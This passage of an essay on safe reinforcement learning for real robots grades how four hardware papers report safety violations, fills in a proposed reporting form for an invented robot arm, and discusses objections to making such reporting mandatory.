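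Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improved ATACOM but tested the new version only in simulation. The original restricts movement near a limit in both directions, so an arm that gets close to the edge of the table has trouble moving away. The new version checks whether an action would bring the arm closer to each limit and ignores any limit that the arm is moving away from. Across three tasks with 15 seeds each, it learned faster, and its violations were generally similar or lower except early in training. Those early violations are a reason for caution when using it on a real arm, a step the paper leaves to future work.

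### What the four hardware papers report

The table grades each paper's main hardware results. "Partly" includes descriptions without numbers and values that appear only on a graph. The grades cover only the papers, so published code or project pages may supply some of the missing information.

| Field | ATACOM | SOOPER | SPiDR | ENPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and controller | Reported | Partly | Partly | Reported |
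| Constraint and sensor | Partly | Partly | Reported | Partly |
| Counting rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missing |
| Prior knowledge | Reported | Partly | Reported | Partly |
| Filter and interventions | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Robot hours and steps | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly |
| Violations over time | Partly | Reported | Not applicable | Missing |
| Safety–performance curve | Missing | Partly | Reported | Missing |
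| Runs and trials | Reported | Reported in part | Reported | Partly |
| Excluded runs and damage | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Raw logs | Missing | Missing | Partly | Missing |

Only nine of the 44 entries are complete. The entries don't rank the papers, since none of the teams set out to fill in such a form and ENPIRE isn't mainly about safety. SPiDR does well partly because there is less to report for a test of finished policies than for a training run. Its curve comes from finished policies tested on the car at the five values of $\lambda$, so it doesn't show learning.

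None of the papers mentions excluded runs or hardware damage. There may have been nothing to report, or the authors may have thought it too minor to include. A form that required authors to write "none" instead of leaving the field blank would settle this.

All three teams that trained on a robot describe how they protected it, but none reports how often the protection intervened on the hardware. For SOOPER, that number would show whether the car was learning to drive safely or relying on its starting policy.

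Reported times can differ from the time implied by the number of steps. Liu and colleagues estimated that learning from scratch on the arm would take more than 100 hours for 3 million steps. At 50 steps per second, the arm would be moving for about 17 of those hours, and resetting the puck would presumably take up much of the rest. In a second hardware experiment by Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER started from 25,000 recorded steps. They describe this as roughly ten minutes of data, but at the car's 60 steps per second it is about seven. These differences matter little in most papers, but they change a violation rate per hour.

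ENPIRE shows that prior knowledge can be hard to specify. Its agents could search the internet, and they started the graphics card insertion task with written notes from the pin task. Any bad contacts that led to those notes contributed to the later result, so a complete form would include them.

### Comparing ATACOM with SOOPER

A reader should in principle be able to compare how much harm these two methods do while a robot learns, because both teams trained on hardware and started from simulated policies.

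1. **Progress.** The arm's success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and the car roughly doubled its reward. These figures measure different things, but the reader can still ask how much harm each robot did on the way to its final performance.
2. **Time.** The arm learned for about 24 hours. The text on the race car gives neither hours nor episodes, so the reader can't calculate a rate for it. A comparison of total violations would still be possible.
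3. **Harm.** For the arm, the paper reports the largest violation in the test episodes. For the car, it reports the average cost during learning. The attempt stops here, because neither number can be converted into the other.

Both papers' safety statements would still be true if the arm had broken its limits many times between tests and the car had hit a tire in every run while its average cost stayed within the limit. The reader therefore can't tell, even roughly, which robot had fewer violations.

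Both learning programs already handle the data needed to count safety violations. All 21 of the arm's limits depend on its joint angles, which the policy receives at every step. The car's cost depends on its position and speed, and SOOPER stores every state it visits. If the teams kept these records, each could count the training episodes with at least one violation. Readers could then compare how often violations happened, but not how serious they were.

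The SPiDR and SOOPER papers don't show whether learning on the car causes more violations than training in simulation and then tuning on the car. Neither paper totals the violations across all the trials behind its result, so the same field is missing here too. The papers otherwise seem easier to compare, because both teams used a race car and the papers share three authors. Wendl and colleagues also combined the two methods in their simulated experiments, using SPiDR to train SOOPER's starting policies.

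### The form filled in

The following entries describe an invented method for the plug arm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and controller | Seven-joint arm. The policy acts 20 times per second and the motor controller 1,000 times. Delay of 30 milliseconds. |
| Constraint and sensor | Contact force of at most 20 newtons, from a wrist sensor read 1,000 times per second. |
| Counting rule | One violation each time the force rises above 20 newtons after at least half a second below it. No limit on the total. |
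| Prior knowledge | Policy trained for 2 million simulated steps, with 3,100 simulated violations. Four pilot runs on the arm to choose settings: 6 hours, 61 violations. |
| Filter and interventions | Filter slows the arm above 15 newtons. It changed 1.8% of actions in the first hour and 0.4% in the third. Three emergency stops: two for a loose cable, one for a hand near the socket. |
| Robot hours and steps | Five runs of 3 hours. The arm moved for 10 of the 15 hours and took 720,000 steps. |
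| Violations over time | 14, 17, 19, 22 and 48 per run. Across all runs, 78 in the first hour, 30 in the second and 12 in the third. |
| Safety–performance curve | Average success of 38% after 5 violations, 57% after 10 and 71% after 20. Three runs ended before 20 and keep their last score. |
| Runs and trials | Five runs. Fifty test trials per finished policy, with 185 successes in 250 and 6 violations. |
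| Excluded runs and damage | One run abandoned after 40 minutes and 9 violations, when a hard push broke the sensor cable. One cable and four sockets replaced. |
| Raw logs | Force, joint angles, and proposed and executed actions for every run, including pilot and abandoned runs. |

The arm pushed too hard 196 times in all: 120 times in the five runs, 61 in the pilot runs, 9 in the abandoned run and 6 in the tests. An abstract could accurately report an average of 24 violations per run, but its readers wouldn't learn that one run had 48 or that another 76 happened outside the five runs. The pilot runs may not matter to a laboratory that can reuse the published settings. A laboratory with different sockets would probably have to do its own tuning, so it should count the 61 pilot violations as part of the harm involved in using the method.

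### Objections to mandatory reporting

The form requires authors only to state how many runs they did, and "one" is an acceptable entry. Requiring repeated runs would be impractical. Five runs like the one on the air hockey arm would take 120 hours, and training one competing method as often would take another 120. Few laboratories could spend that much robot time on every paper. Reviewers may still treat the form as a minimum standard and reject papers that honestly report a single run. Journals would have to tell them that a single run limits what the authors can conclude but is not in itself a reason for rejection.

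Repeated runs also wear out the robot, and an unsafe baseline can damage it. RAMU's falls on the Go1 show how a fair hardware comparison can put the robot at risk. A team could reasonably stop a baseline early once it has clearly failed, under a rule set beforehand, or run it only in simulation. The form should record that decision. Counting violations in runs that are already planned causes no extra wear.

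Companies may fairly object that raw logs, which can reveal how a controller works, and details of an unreleased product would give away commercial secrets. Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold totals. ENPIRE is partly the work of Nvidia researchers, who published their code, their cameras' model numbers and even the version of the graphics driver. A count of broken limits would have revealed much less about the system. A company may also want to withhold such a count because customers or lawyers could use it. The form should let companies mark a field "withheld", which at least tells readers that the information exists.

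A more fundamental objection is that one form can't suit a walking robot, a race car and an arm, because their violations are of different kinds. The form can only ensure that every team answers the same questions. Hours, interventions, abandoned runs and repairs are roughly comparable across robots, but violation counts can be used to rank methods only if the constraint and the counting rule match. Repair costs are a poor common unit because they depend heavily on how fragile the robot is and how well the team protected it.

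Finally, authors could fill in the form in ways that make a method look safer than it is. In the invented example, calling the worst run a hardware fault would lower the average from 24 violations to 18. Counting all contacts within ten seconds as one event could lower it further, and so could having an operator stop the arm early. Authors could also move risky exploration into pilot runs. The fields for excluded runs, interventions and tuning make these choices visible, and raw logs let others recount with a different rule. Registering the counting rule before training would also help. A team could still leave a run out altogether, but sharing the robot's complete operating log would make that harder to hide.

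### What to require now

The fields differ greatly in how much extra work they take.

| Extra work | Fields |
|---|---|
| Writing down what the team already knows | Robot and controller, constraint and sensor, counting rule, prior knowledge, runs and trials, excluded runs and damage |
| Saving data during training and counting afterward | Filter and interventions, robot hours and steps, violations over time, a curve from the existing runs, logs of readings and actions |
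| More robot time or a lot of storage | Curves from retraining at several limits, more runs, competing methods on the robot, complete video |

Journals and conferences could require everything in the first two rows now, with an exemption for logs that contain trade secrets. Most sensor data is small enough to store easily. In the invented example, the force sensor produces 54 million readings in 15 hours, or about 216 megabytes at four bytes each. Video files are much larger, so it would be reasonable to require only short clips of each violation and intervention.

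Teams have to decide to keep the data before they start. For example, ENPIRE saves each attempt in its own folder but clears old attempts from an agent's workspace before a new session so that the agent starts fresh. A team using such a system would need to copy the folders elsewhere first to count the violations later.
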